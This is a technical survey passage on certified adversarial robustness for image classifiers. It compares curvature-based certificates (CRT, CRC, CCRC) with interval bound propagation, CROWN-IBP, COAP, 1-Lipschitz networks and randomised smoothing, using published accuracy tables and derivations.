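| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.66% | 17.32% | 8.56% |

Certified accuracy at radius 0.3 on the same MNIST network ranges from 2% to 89%, depending on the certifier. CRC likewise certifies almost nothing at radius 0.5 on a deep network that wasn't trained with the curvature penalty.

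Training directly on linear bounds is slow, and Zhang and colleagues found that the weights hardly grew, or even shrank, as the allowed perturbation increased. They suspect that this training restrains the network too much. CROWN-IBP, their compromise, finds each neuron's range with intervals, which take little compute, and applies backward substitution only to the final margins. The loss uses a weighted mixture of the two lower bounds, which is itself a valid lower bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy from IBP's 44.12% to 53.97%, and on MNIST at 0.3 from 91.45% to 92.98%. In a small test, COAP took eight times as long and used four times as much memory, even with a shortcut based on random projections.

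### The 2020 results

Singla and Feizi compared the methods on fully connected networks. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58 on MNIST, they report these certified accuracies:

| Layers | CRT | Best rival | Difference | Share of CRT's certificates that would have to fail to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.79% | 44.96% | 24.83 points | 36% |
| 3 | 57.78% | 44.74% | 13.04 points | 23% |
| 4 | 53.19% | 44.66% | 8.53 points | 16% |

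CRT has a large lead with two layers, but the lead shrinks by two-thirds with four. CRT's certified accuracy falls by 17 points, probably because its curvature bound loosens with every added layer, while the best rival's hardly changes. The results stop at four layers, so it is unclear whether CRT would still lead with six or eight.

At radius 0.5, certified accuracy for two-layer networks is 95.5% with CRT and 91.38% with the best competing method. Both methods certify most images at this radius, which leaves less room for a difference.

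*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which extended COAP to larger networks, introduced the radius of 1.58 to give an $\ell_2$ ball with about the same volume as the set of changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The conversion formula is rough, and an exact match would give a radius of about 1.36. No two MNIST digits are closer than 3.24, which is more than twice 1.58, so a classifier could in principle be robust at this radius on every image.

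The second problem is much harder to certify than the first, despite the equal volume. At 0.1 per pixel, COAP's best single network certified 96.33% of test images, a record that Gowal and colleagues later beat. At the $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, no single network in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* certified more than 44.53%. CRT's lead is therefore on a task that is unusually difficult for its rivals.

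### One rival class or nine

A bigger problem is that the certified accuracies for CRT and interval bound propagation may not have been measured by the same test. Singla and Feizi describe CRT as a targeted method, and by default they certify only against the runner-up class, although another class can have a nearer boundary.

COAP and CROWN-IBP probably had to certify each image against every other class, not just the runner-up. Singla and Feizi turned randomised smoothing, which certifies a noisy version of the classifier, into a two-class problem to match CRT, but they describe no such change for COAP or CROWN-IBP. Their COAP results are also close to the 43.52% to 44.53% in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, where an image needs a certificate against every other class. If Singla and Feizi had tested COAP only against the runner-up, its certified accuracy would probably be noticeably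 higher. This is good circumstantial evidence, though an easier test on a weaker network could give a similar result.

It is hard to say how much of CRT's lead would survive an equal test. To erase the two-layer network's lead, more than a third of its certified images would have to fail against some other class, which seems unlikely. At radius 0.5, however, only about 4% would have to fail. For the four-layer network the figure is only about a sixth, so I would not put much weight on its lead.

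 The closed-form radius would make the check itself quick.

Training may widen the gap between the two tests. CRT penalises the curvature bound for the correct class and the runner-up, so the bounds for pairs of classes that the network seldom confuses are penalised less directly. The bounds for all pairs depend on mostly the same weights, which limits how far they can diverge, but the output-layer weights differ from pair to pair.

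### Boxes, balls and other differences

IBP's intervals suit the $\ell_\infty$ norm because the allowed changes form a box, with one independent interval per pixel, and training can arrange the weights so that boxes remain a good fit in later layers. A box around an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.58, however, would let every pixel change by 1.58 at once, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

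Zhang and colleagues point out that IBP can start with tighter intervals. By Hölder's inequality, a first-layer neuron with weight vector $W_i$ can change by at most $\rho\|W_i\|_2$, and IBP can use that as the half-width. Each interval is then exact, but the intervals together still form a box. If 784 neurons each copy one pixel, the true change across all of them has length at most 1.58, while the corner of the box is $28 \times 1.58 = 44$ away. This layer has no such loss under $\ell_\infty$, where the input region is already a box.

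CROWN-IBP recovers some of this in its backward pass, which measures $a$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. But the lines it uses depend on the neurons' ranges, which come from the boxes. COAP handles $\ell_2$ more naturally by replacing one norm in its objective. So the 2020 result is better evidence of how CRT compares with COAP than of how it compares with IBP at its best.

The choice of $\gamma$ also favours CRT. On the deeper networks, CRT leads with a larger penalty than the usual $\gamma = 0.01$. At $\gamma = 0.01$, it certifies only 14.21% of images at this radius with three layers, far below the other methods, and even fewer with four. Choosing a penalty to suit the radius is legitimate, since the other methods also train for a chosen radius. But CRT's lead depends on this tuning, and the other methods' results might improve with equal effort.

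Two other differences seem less important. CRT needs a smooth activation, whereas COAP and CROWN-IBP were developed around ReLU, so the networks aren't identical. The comparison also used fully connected networks, whereas the rival methods were developed on convolutional ones. This probably didn't lower COAP's certified accuracy on MNIST, because its best single convolutional network in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reached 44.53%, about the same as the best rival in the 2020 comparison.

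CRT doesn't seem to give up clean accuracy for its certificates either. The four-layer network that certifies 53.19% of images classifies 95.60% correctly without a perturbation, compared with 87% to 88% for the single COAP networks from 2018.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reports a higher figure than CRT's at the same radius, 75.58%, for a cascade of networks. Each network trains on the images that its predecessors couldn't certify, and the first network to certify an image supplies the prediction. The cascade's clean accuracy was only 80.43%. More seriously, each network's proof is sound, but the proofs together don't show that the cascade's prediction is stable, so the 75.58% isn't comparable with CRT's result. For example, suppose the first network labels an image 3 but can't certify it, and the second certifies it as an 8. The cascade then outputs 8. On a slightly different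 image, the first network may certify its label of 3, and the cascade would output 3.

Singla and Feizi used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for the comparison, both datasets of 784-pixel greyscale images. The comparison does not include CIFAR-10, although they trained networks on it with the curvature penalty.

Published figures allow a rough comparison on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255:

| Method and network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
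|---|---|---|
| COAP, small convolutional network | 55.28% | 46.27% |
| COAP, large convolutional network | 59.76% | 50.60% |
| COAP, residual network | 61.20% | 51.96% |
| CCRC, six fully connected layers | 56.19% | 47.16% |

The COAP results are from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, and the last row is the curvature-penalised network of Entesari and colleagues. Curvature does about as well as COAP on a small network and worse on the larger ones. This shows that the MNIST lead doesn't automatically carry over to harder images, but it isn't evidence that COAP's bounds are better, because the CCRC network is fully connected.

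### CRC and CROWN on the same networks

Comparing training methods mixes up how robust the networks are with how much of that robustness a certifier can prove. Singla and Feizi also ran CRC and CROWN on the same sigmoid networks, so differences between those results come from the certifiers. In four-layer networks trained without the curvature penalty, CROWN's mean certified radius is roughly 40 times CRC's, but with the penalty, CRC's is 2.6 times CROWN's. In two-layer networks trained with PGD or TRADES, CRC certifies about 2.2 times the distance that CROWN does, but with three layers, CROWN certifies three to four times the distance that CRC does.

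The pattern makes sense given what each method assumes. CROWN computes each neuron's range over the perturbations being considered. As the radius shrinks, the ranges narrow and the two lines bounding each activation get closer to the true curve, so CROWN can nearly always certify some useful distance. CRC relies on a single $K$ that must hold for every input. With $K = 343{,}582$, the value Singla and Feizi found for a four-layer network trained without the penalty, even a margin of 10 and a gradient of zero give a closed-form radius of only 0.0076.

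Once training has lowered $K$, the curvature-based certificate overtakes CROWN's. CROWN's ranges widen as the radius grows. The sigmoid is far from straight over a wide range, so the gap between the two lines that bound it grows quickly, and these looser lines widen the next layer's ranges further. $K$ bounds the curvature at every distance from the input, so it does not increase with the radius.

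Both proofs are valid, so one can run both and keep the larger radius for each image. The curvature penalty raises the four-layer network's mean radius about fivefold, from 0.195 to 1.053, when measured by the better of the two certifiers. With CRC alone, the improvement would appear to be 200-fold, but most of that comes from CRC becoming usable on the network trained with the penalty.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the leading exact verifiers now combine fast linear bounds like CROWN's with branch and bound, and add further constraints through Lagrange multipliers. Such a verifier might well certify larger radii on these networks than CROWN did in 2020, including on those where CRC outperformed it.

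### IBP-based training since 2020

IBP remains central to certified training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent leading methods, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) says the state of the art relies on it.

Researchers still train with loose intervals because these are easier to optimise than tight linear bounds, and they usually mix in adversarial examples. They now verify the finished network with a slower and much tighter method. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* explains that recent methods combine intervals and adversarial examples so that branch and bound will succeed afterwards. CRT also combines perturbed images with a provable bound, but it uses the same bound for training and for the final certificate.

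*CTBENCH* (2024) reimplemented and tuned the main methods under common conditions. Its MNIST results for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel include the following:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy in earlier publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47% | about 0% | not given |
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | 97.95% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% | 98.21% | 97.76% |
| SABR | 99.08% | 98.40% | 98.22% |
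| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.37% | 98.38% |

The newer methods SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP build on IBP. In earlier publications, the best of them led plain IBP by 0.44 points. With equal tuning, the lead shrinks to 0.26 points, and CROWN-IBP falls slightly behind plain IBP. Differences this small are little evidence for or against CRT's much larger lead at radius 1.58, but better tuning could often have improved older baselines.

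The PGD row resembles CRC's zeros for adversarially trained networks. The network in that row kept 98.97% accuracy under attack, yet the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Even modern verifiers can fail to certify a network that wasn't trained to be verifiable.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* criticises how *CTBENCH* chose its settings. The tuning took up to 250 evaluations and targeted one trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, which often favoured certified accuracy and greatly reduced clean accuracy on some benchmarks. The same objection applies to comparing CRT with other methods at a single radius. A fairer comparison would show the clean and certified accuracy each method can reach across a range of settings.

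*CTBENCH* measures perturbations per pixel throughout, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. It tunes methods from the IBP line of work, not curvature-based ones, so it doesn't repeat the 2020 comparison.

Interval bound propagation's per-pixel figures can't replace an $\ell_2$ test, either. A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only 0.1, because the whole change might fall on one pixel. CRT's networks are also poorly suited to the per-pixel test. In the four-layer sigmoid network with the strongest penalty, where $K = 2.69$, the curvature term for a change of 0.1 per pixel subtracts 10.5 from the margin, about three times as much as at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58.

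## Comparison with Lipschitz-constrained networks and randomised smoothing

In the $\ell_2$ norm, curvature-based certification has stronger competitors than interval methods. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, name two families as the state of the art: networks with a small, known Lipschitz constant, and randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's decisions over random noise.

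### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, one evaluation of the network gives a certified radius against every rival class, equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$. A curvature certificate also requires a gradient for each rival.

SLL, a design that Araujo and others introduced in 2022, uses residual layers of the form

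$$x \mapsto x - 2W D^{-1}\sigma(W^\top x + b), \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j \big|W^\top W\big|_{ij},$$

where $D$ is diagonal. The Jacobian of this layer is $I - 2WD^{-1}SW^\top$, with the activation's slopes, all between 0 and 1, on the diagonal of $S$. The row sums make $D$ large enough that $D - W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of $WD^{-1}SW^\top$ therefore lie between 0 and 1, and those of the Jacobian between −1 and 1. This holds for any $W$ without zero columns, so ordinary gradient descent can train the layer.

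Knowing a network's Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee large certified radii. An ordinary network can increase its margins by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so its training loss must explicitly reward large margins. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10 in which an ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2 on an image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on that image.

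A common loss subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, and divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$. With two classes and margin $f$, it equals

$$\tau\log\left(1 + e^{(m-f)/\tau}\right).$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin $f$ is $-1/(1+e^{(f-m)/\tau})$. At a low temperature $\tau$, training increases almost only the margins that are below $m$, so setting $m = \sqrt{2}\rho$ trains for certificates at radius $\rho$. At a higher temperature, it also increases margins that already exceed $m$. Brau and colleagues note that this raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy more.

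### Adding a curvature penalty on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on their curvature bound. Lip-3C1F is a small SLL network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The other two, 6C2F (six convolutional and two fully connected layers) and 6F (six fully connected layers), have no built-in Lipschitz limit. They compared these two with CRM, a 2023 method by Fazlyab and others that trains for large margins while penalising a bound on the Lipschitz constant.

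| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lip-3C1F | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Lip-3C1F | SLL + CCRC | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |
| 6C2F | Standard | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6C2F | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| 6C2F | CCRC | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 6F | Standard | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
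| 6F | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| 6F | CCRC | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |

On the SLL network, the penalty raises certified accuracy by 1.6, 4.3 and 5.1 points at the three radii and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. A 1-Lipschitz network can also trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy without a curvature penalty, for example through the temperature in its loss. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists two networks that show how large such differences can be. On CIFAR-10, AOL has 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255, while BRONet has 81.6% and 42.5%. Entesari and colleagues don't report results for an SLL network without the penalty, retuned to about 53% clean accuracy, so the penalty may have done no better than a change of temperature.

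The activation may also explain part of the difference. SLL layers normally use ReLU, which has no finite curvature bound, so the penalised network needs a smooth activation.

The results against CRM are stronger because CCRC improves both measures. Its certified accuracy is 9 to 17 points higher at every radius, and its clean accuracy is 1.5 to 2.6 points higher. The convolutional network's clean accuracy is almost 19 points lower with CCRC than with standard training. This drop is partly deliberate, since Entesari and colleagues raise the penalty's weight while training accuracy is above 60% and lower it when accuracy falls below that.

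Surprisingly, the fully connected network beats the convolutional one at every radius, although convolutions suit images much better. This is probably because the convolutional network's depth of eight layers makes its curvature bound looser, so the penalty has to restrict the network more.

The 6F result also matches that of COAP's best single network at 36/255, whereas the weaker 6F network in the earlier comparison fell almost five points short.

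### The certificate's share of the gain

CCRC and CRM differ in both training and certification. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the certificate, so CCRC's lead there comes from training alone. Separating the effects of training and certification on certified accuracy would require certifying each network both ways. Entesari and colleagues compared the curvature and Lipschitz radii on a curvature-penalised 6F network. The curvature radius was at least as large on every test image, so the certificate contributes to the gain on that network, but they didn't report the network's certified accuracy under the Lipschitz certificate. They also didn't apply curvature certificates to the CRM networks.

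The penalty probably improves the Lipschitz certificate too, because training that lowers the curvature bound tends to lower the Lipschitz constants inside it.

For the SLL network, we can bound how much of the gain comes from the certificate. Applying the slope limit $L$ and the curvature limit $K$ together adds at most $(L-G)^2/(2KL)$ to the Lipschitz radius, where $G$ is the length of the margin's gradient at the input. With $L = \sqrt{2}$, this is at most $0.71/K$, reached when $G = 0$. Even when $G = 0$, enlarging a radius by 36/255 would take a $K$ of 5 or less. Entesari and colleagues don't report $K$ for this network, but any gain above $0.71/K$ must come from training.

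### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base classifier, and replaces its decision with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every pixel, repeats this many times, and returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class for a noisy copy of $x$. If $p(x)$ is above ½, the vote has certified radius

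$$s\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$ give a radius of 0.64.

The reason is that $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has Lipschitz constant $1/s$, and it has to fall to zero before the winning class can lose its majority. Smoothing is therefore another Lipschitz method, as Brau and colleagues point out, but its constant comes from the noise rather than from the architecture. The base classifier can be a network of any size with any activation. However, the guarantee covers only the majority vote, and the base classifier's own prediction may still be fragile.

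Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certifier draws $N$ noisy copies and uses a lower limit on $p$ that holds with high probability, often 99.9%. Even if all $N$ copies get the same label, this limit is only $0.001^{1/N}$. With $s = 0.5$, the radius can't exceed 1.23 for 1,000 copies or 1.91 for 100,000, however confident the classifier is. A failure probability of 0.1% per image also allows about ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000. Hu and colleagues report that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations, which has kept most tests to 1,000 images or fewer.

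### Why the noise also limits curvature

Averaging over noise bounds the Hessian as well as the slope. Let $c(z)$ be 1 where the base classifier returns the winning class and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}[c(x+\epsilon)] = \int c(z)\,g(z-x)\,dz,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $g$ its Gaussian density. In the integral, $x$ appears only inside $g$, which is smooth. So $p$ has derivatives of every order even though $c$ jumps between 0 and 1. Differentiating $g$ once gives the gradient identity in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, and differentiating it again gives the Hessian:

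$$\nabla p(x) = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\,c(x+\epsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla^2 p(x) = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[c(x+\epsilon)\left(\frac{\epsilon\epsilon^\top}{s^2} - I\right)\right].$$

Take any unit vector $v$ and let $u = v^\top\epsilon/s$, which is a standard normal variable. The curvature of $p$ along $v$ is

$$v^\top \nabla^2 p(x)\,v = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x+\epsilon)\,(u^2-1)\big].$$

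Since $c$ is 0 or 1 and $u^2 - 1$ is never below −1, the expectation is at least −1. Since $u^2 - 1$ averages to zero, the expectation also equals $\mathbb{E}[(1-c)(1-u^2)]$, which is at most 1. Every eigenvalue of the Hessian therefore lies between $-1/s^2$ and $1/s^2$.

The proof requires only that the network's decision be 0 or 1, so neither depth nor large weights can loosen the bound. Singla and Feizi also proved in 2020 that smoothing bounds curvature.

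The best constant is slightly less than half as large. The expectation is lowest when $c = 1$ for $|u| < 1$ and $c = 0$ elsewhere, which gives $-2\varphi(1) = -0.484$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The same argument bounds upward curvature, so $K = 0.484/s^2$ is the smallest constant valid for every base classifier.

### How much the gradient adds to smoothing

With this $K$, we can treat $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ as the margin and use the closed-form curvature radius. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* gives a better answer: the largest radius that anyone can certify from $p$ and its gradient length $G$ alone. The paper proves that the winning class's probability at distance $r$ is at least

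$$\Phi\left(\beta - \frac{r}{s}\right) - \Phi\left(\alpha - \frac{r}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ satisfy $\Phi(\beta) - \Phi(\alpha) = p$ and $\varphi(\beta) - \varphi(\alpha) = sG$. The certified radius is the distance at which this bound falls to ½. A base classifier that returns the winning class only between two parallel planes attains the bound exactly.

For $s = 1$ and $p = 0.8$, the three certificates compare as follows:

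| Gradient length | Standard smoothing | Closed form, $K = 0.484$ | Tight second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| 0.28 (the maximum) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

With the simpler bound $K = 1$, even the first row's closed-form radius would be 0.77, which is less than standard smoothing certifies without using gradient information.

A zero gradient gives the largest radius, but the gain is limited even in a space with thousands of dimensions. The wrong classes need not surround the image evenly, because two regions on opposite sides are enough to balance the gradient. Each region then holds half of the 20% probability of a wrong answer, so the radius is close to the 1.28 that standard smoothing would certify at $p = 0.9$. For a confident prediction with $p = 0.99$, knowing that the gradient is zero raises the radius only from 2.33 to 2.58. The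 certificate is tight, so no proof can certify a larger radius from the same two numbers.

The gradient is also hard to measure. Backpropagation fails for a base classifier that returns 0 or 1, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. It is also unreliable for a differentiable classifier, which might rise very steeply in regions so small that the samples miss them. The alternative is to average $\epsilon\,c(x+\epsilon)$ over many samples, but the number needed grows with the number of pixels. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* uses 100 million samples in an experiment with MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

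*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) independently derived the same certificate. It reports that estimating the full gradient takes 10 billion samples for a CIFAR image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet one. An $\ell_2$ certificate needs only the gradient's length, which takes fewer samples to estimate, but the number still grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A variant called Gaussian dipole smoothing removes the dependence on image size, but its certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are only marginally larger than those of standard smoothing.

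### CRT against smoothing

Singla and Feizi report higher certified accuracy for CRT than for standard randomised smoothing on networks with two and three layers, but they don't claim this for four-layer networks. They also warn that the results aren't directly comparable, because CRT's certificates are deterministic and smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability. At equal certified accuracy, CRT would therefore give the stronger guarantee.

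The choice of networks favours CRT more. Smoothing's main advantage is that it works with networks of any size, which matters little in a test on small fully connected ones. CRT's lead on networks with two and three layers therefore shows that curvature is competitive where its bound is reasonably tight, but it gives little evidence about the large convolutional networks for which people normally use smoothing.

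CRT has a clearer advantage in computing time. A CRT network classifies an image with one evaluation, whereas a smoothed classifier needs many even to make a prediction.

### Deterministic certificates in 2026

Lipschitz-constrained networks have improved a great deal since the CCRC experiments. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. It keeps its weight matrices orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. Earlier methods mostly computed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step. LipNeXt instead updates the weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, which takes less computation. It also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the features by one position and so preserve length too.

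These are the CIFAR-10 results, with the strongest CCRC network for comparison:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRC, 6F | 4 million | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
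| LipNeXt, extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Scale and data account for much of the gap. The large SLL network certifies 19.8 points more at 36/255 than the one-million-parameter SLL network in the CCRC experiments, where the curvature penalty added 1.6 points. Those experiments didn't test the penalty on a network as large as the first, so the table doesn't show how a large curvature-penalised network would perform.

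On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2% at radius 36/255. A second version, trained for radius 1, classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. The lead is narrower at 36/255, where BRONet certifies 40.7% with 86 million parameters when it trains on extra generated images, which LipNeXt didn't use on ImageNet.

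These certificates assume that the Lipschitz constant is 1. LipNeXt updates its weights with a truncated series that leaves them slightly non-orthogonal, and corrects the error once per epoch. It also trains in 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the constant holds then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A strict proof would need an upper bound on the norms of the final weights.

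LipNeXt doesn't use curvature. Its activation takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the rest unchanged, so the network has kinks and no finite curvature bound $K$. Brau and colleagues' tutorial of October 2026 covers many ways to limit a network's slope but not curvature certificates. The closest combination of the two approaches is still Singla and Feizi's 2022 design, which puts a small network certified by CRC on top of 1-Lipschitz layers.

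This separation makes sense because orthogonal layers and absolute-value activations keep the gradient close to the Lipschitz limit almost everywhere. The better a 1-Lipschitz network is, therefore, the less a curvature bound can add.

For example, suppose the correct class occupies the interval from −1 to 1. The ideal 1-Lipschitz margin is $1 - |x|$, which equals the distance to the boundary, so the Lipschitz certificate is exact at every point. A smooth network has to round off the tip. If it does so with a parabola of curvature 5, the margin at $x = 0$ drops to 0.9, and so does the Lipschitz radius. Using the curvature and slope limits together brings the radius back to 1, so in this example the curvature limit only recovers the loss caused by the smooth activation.
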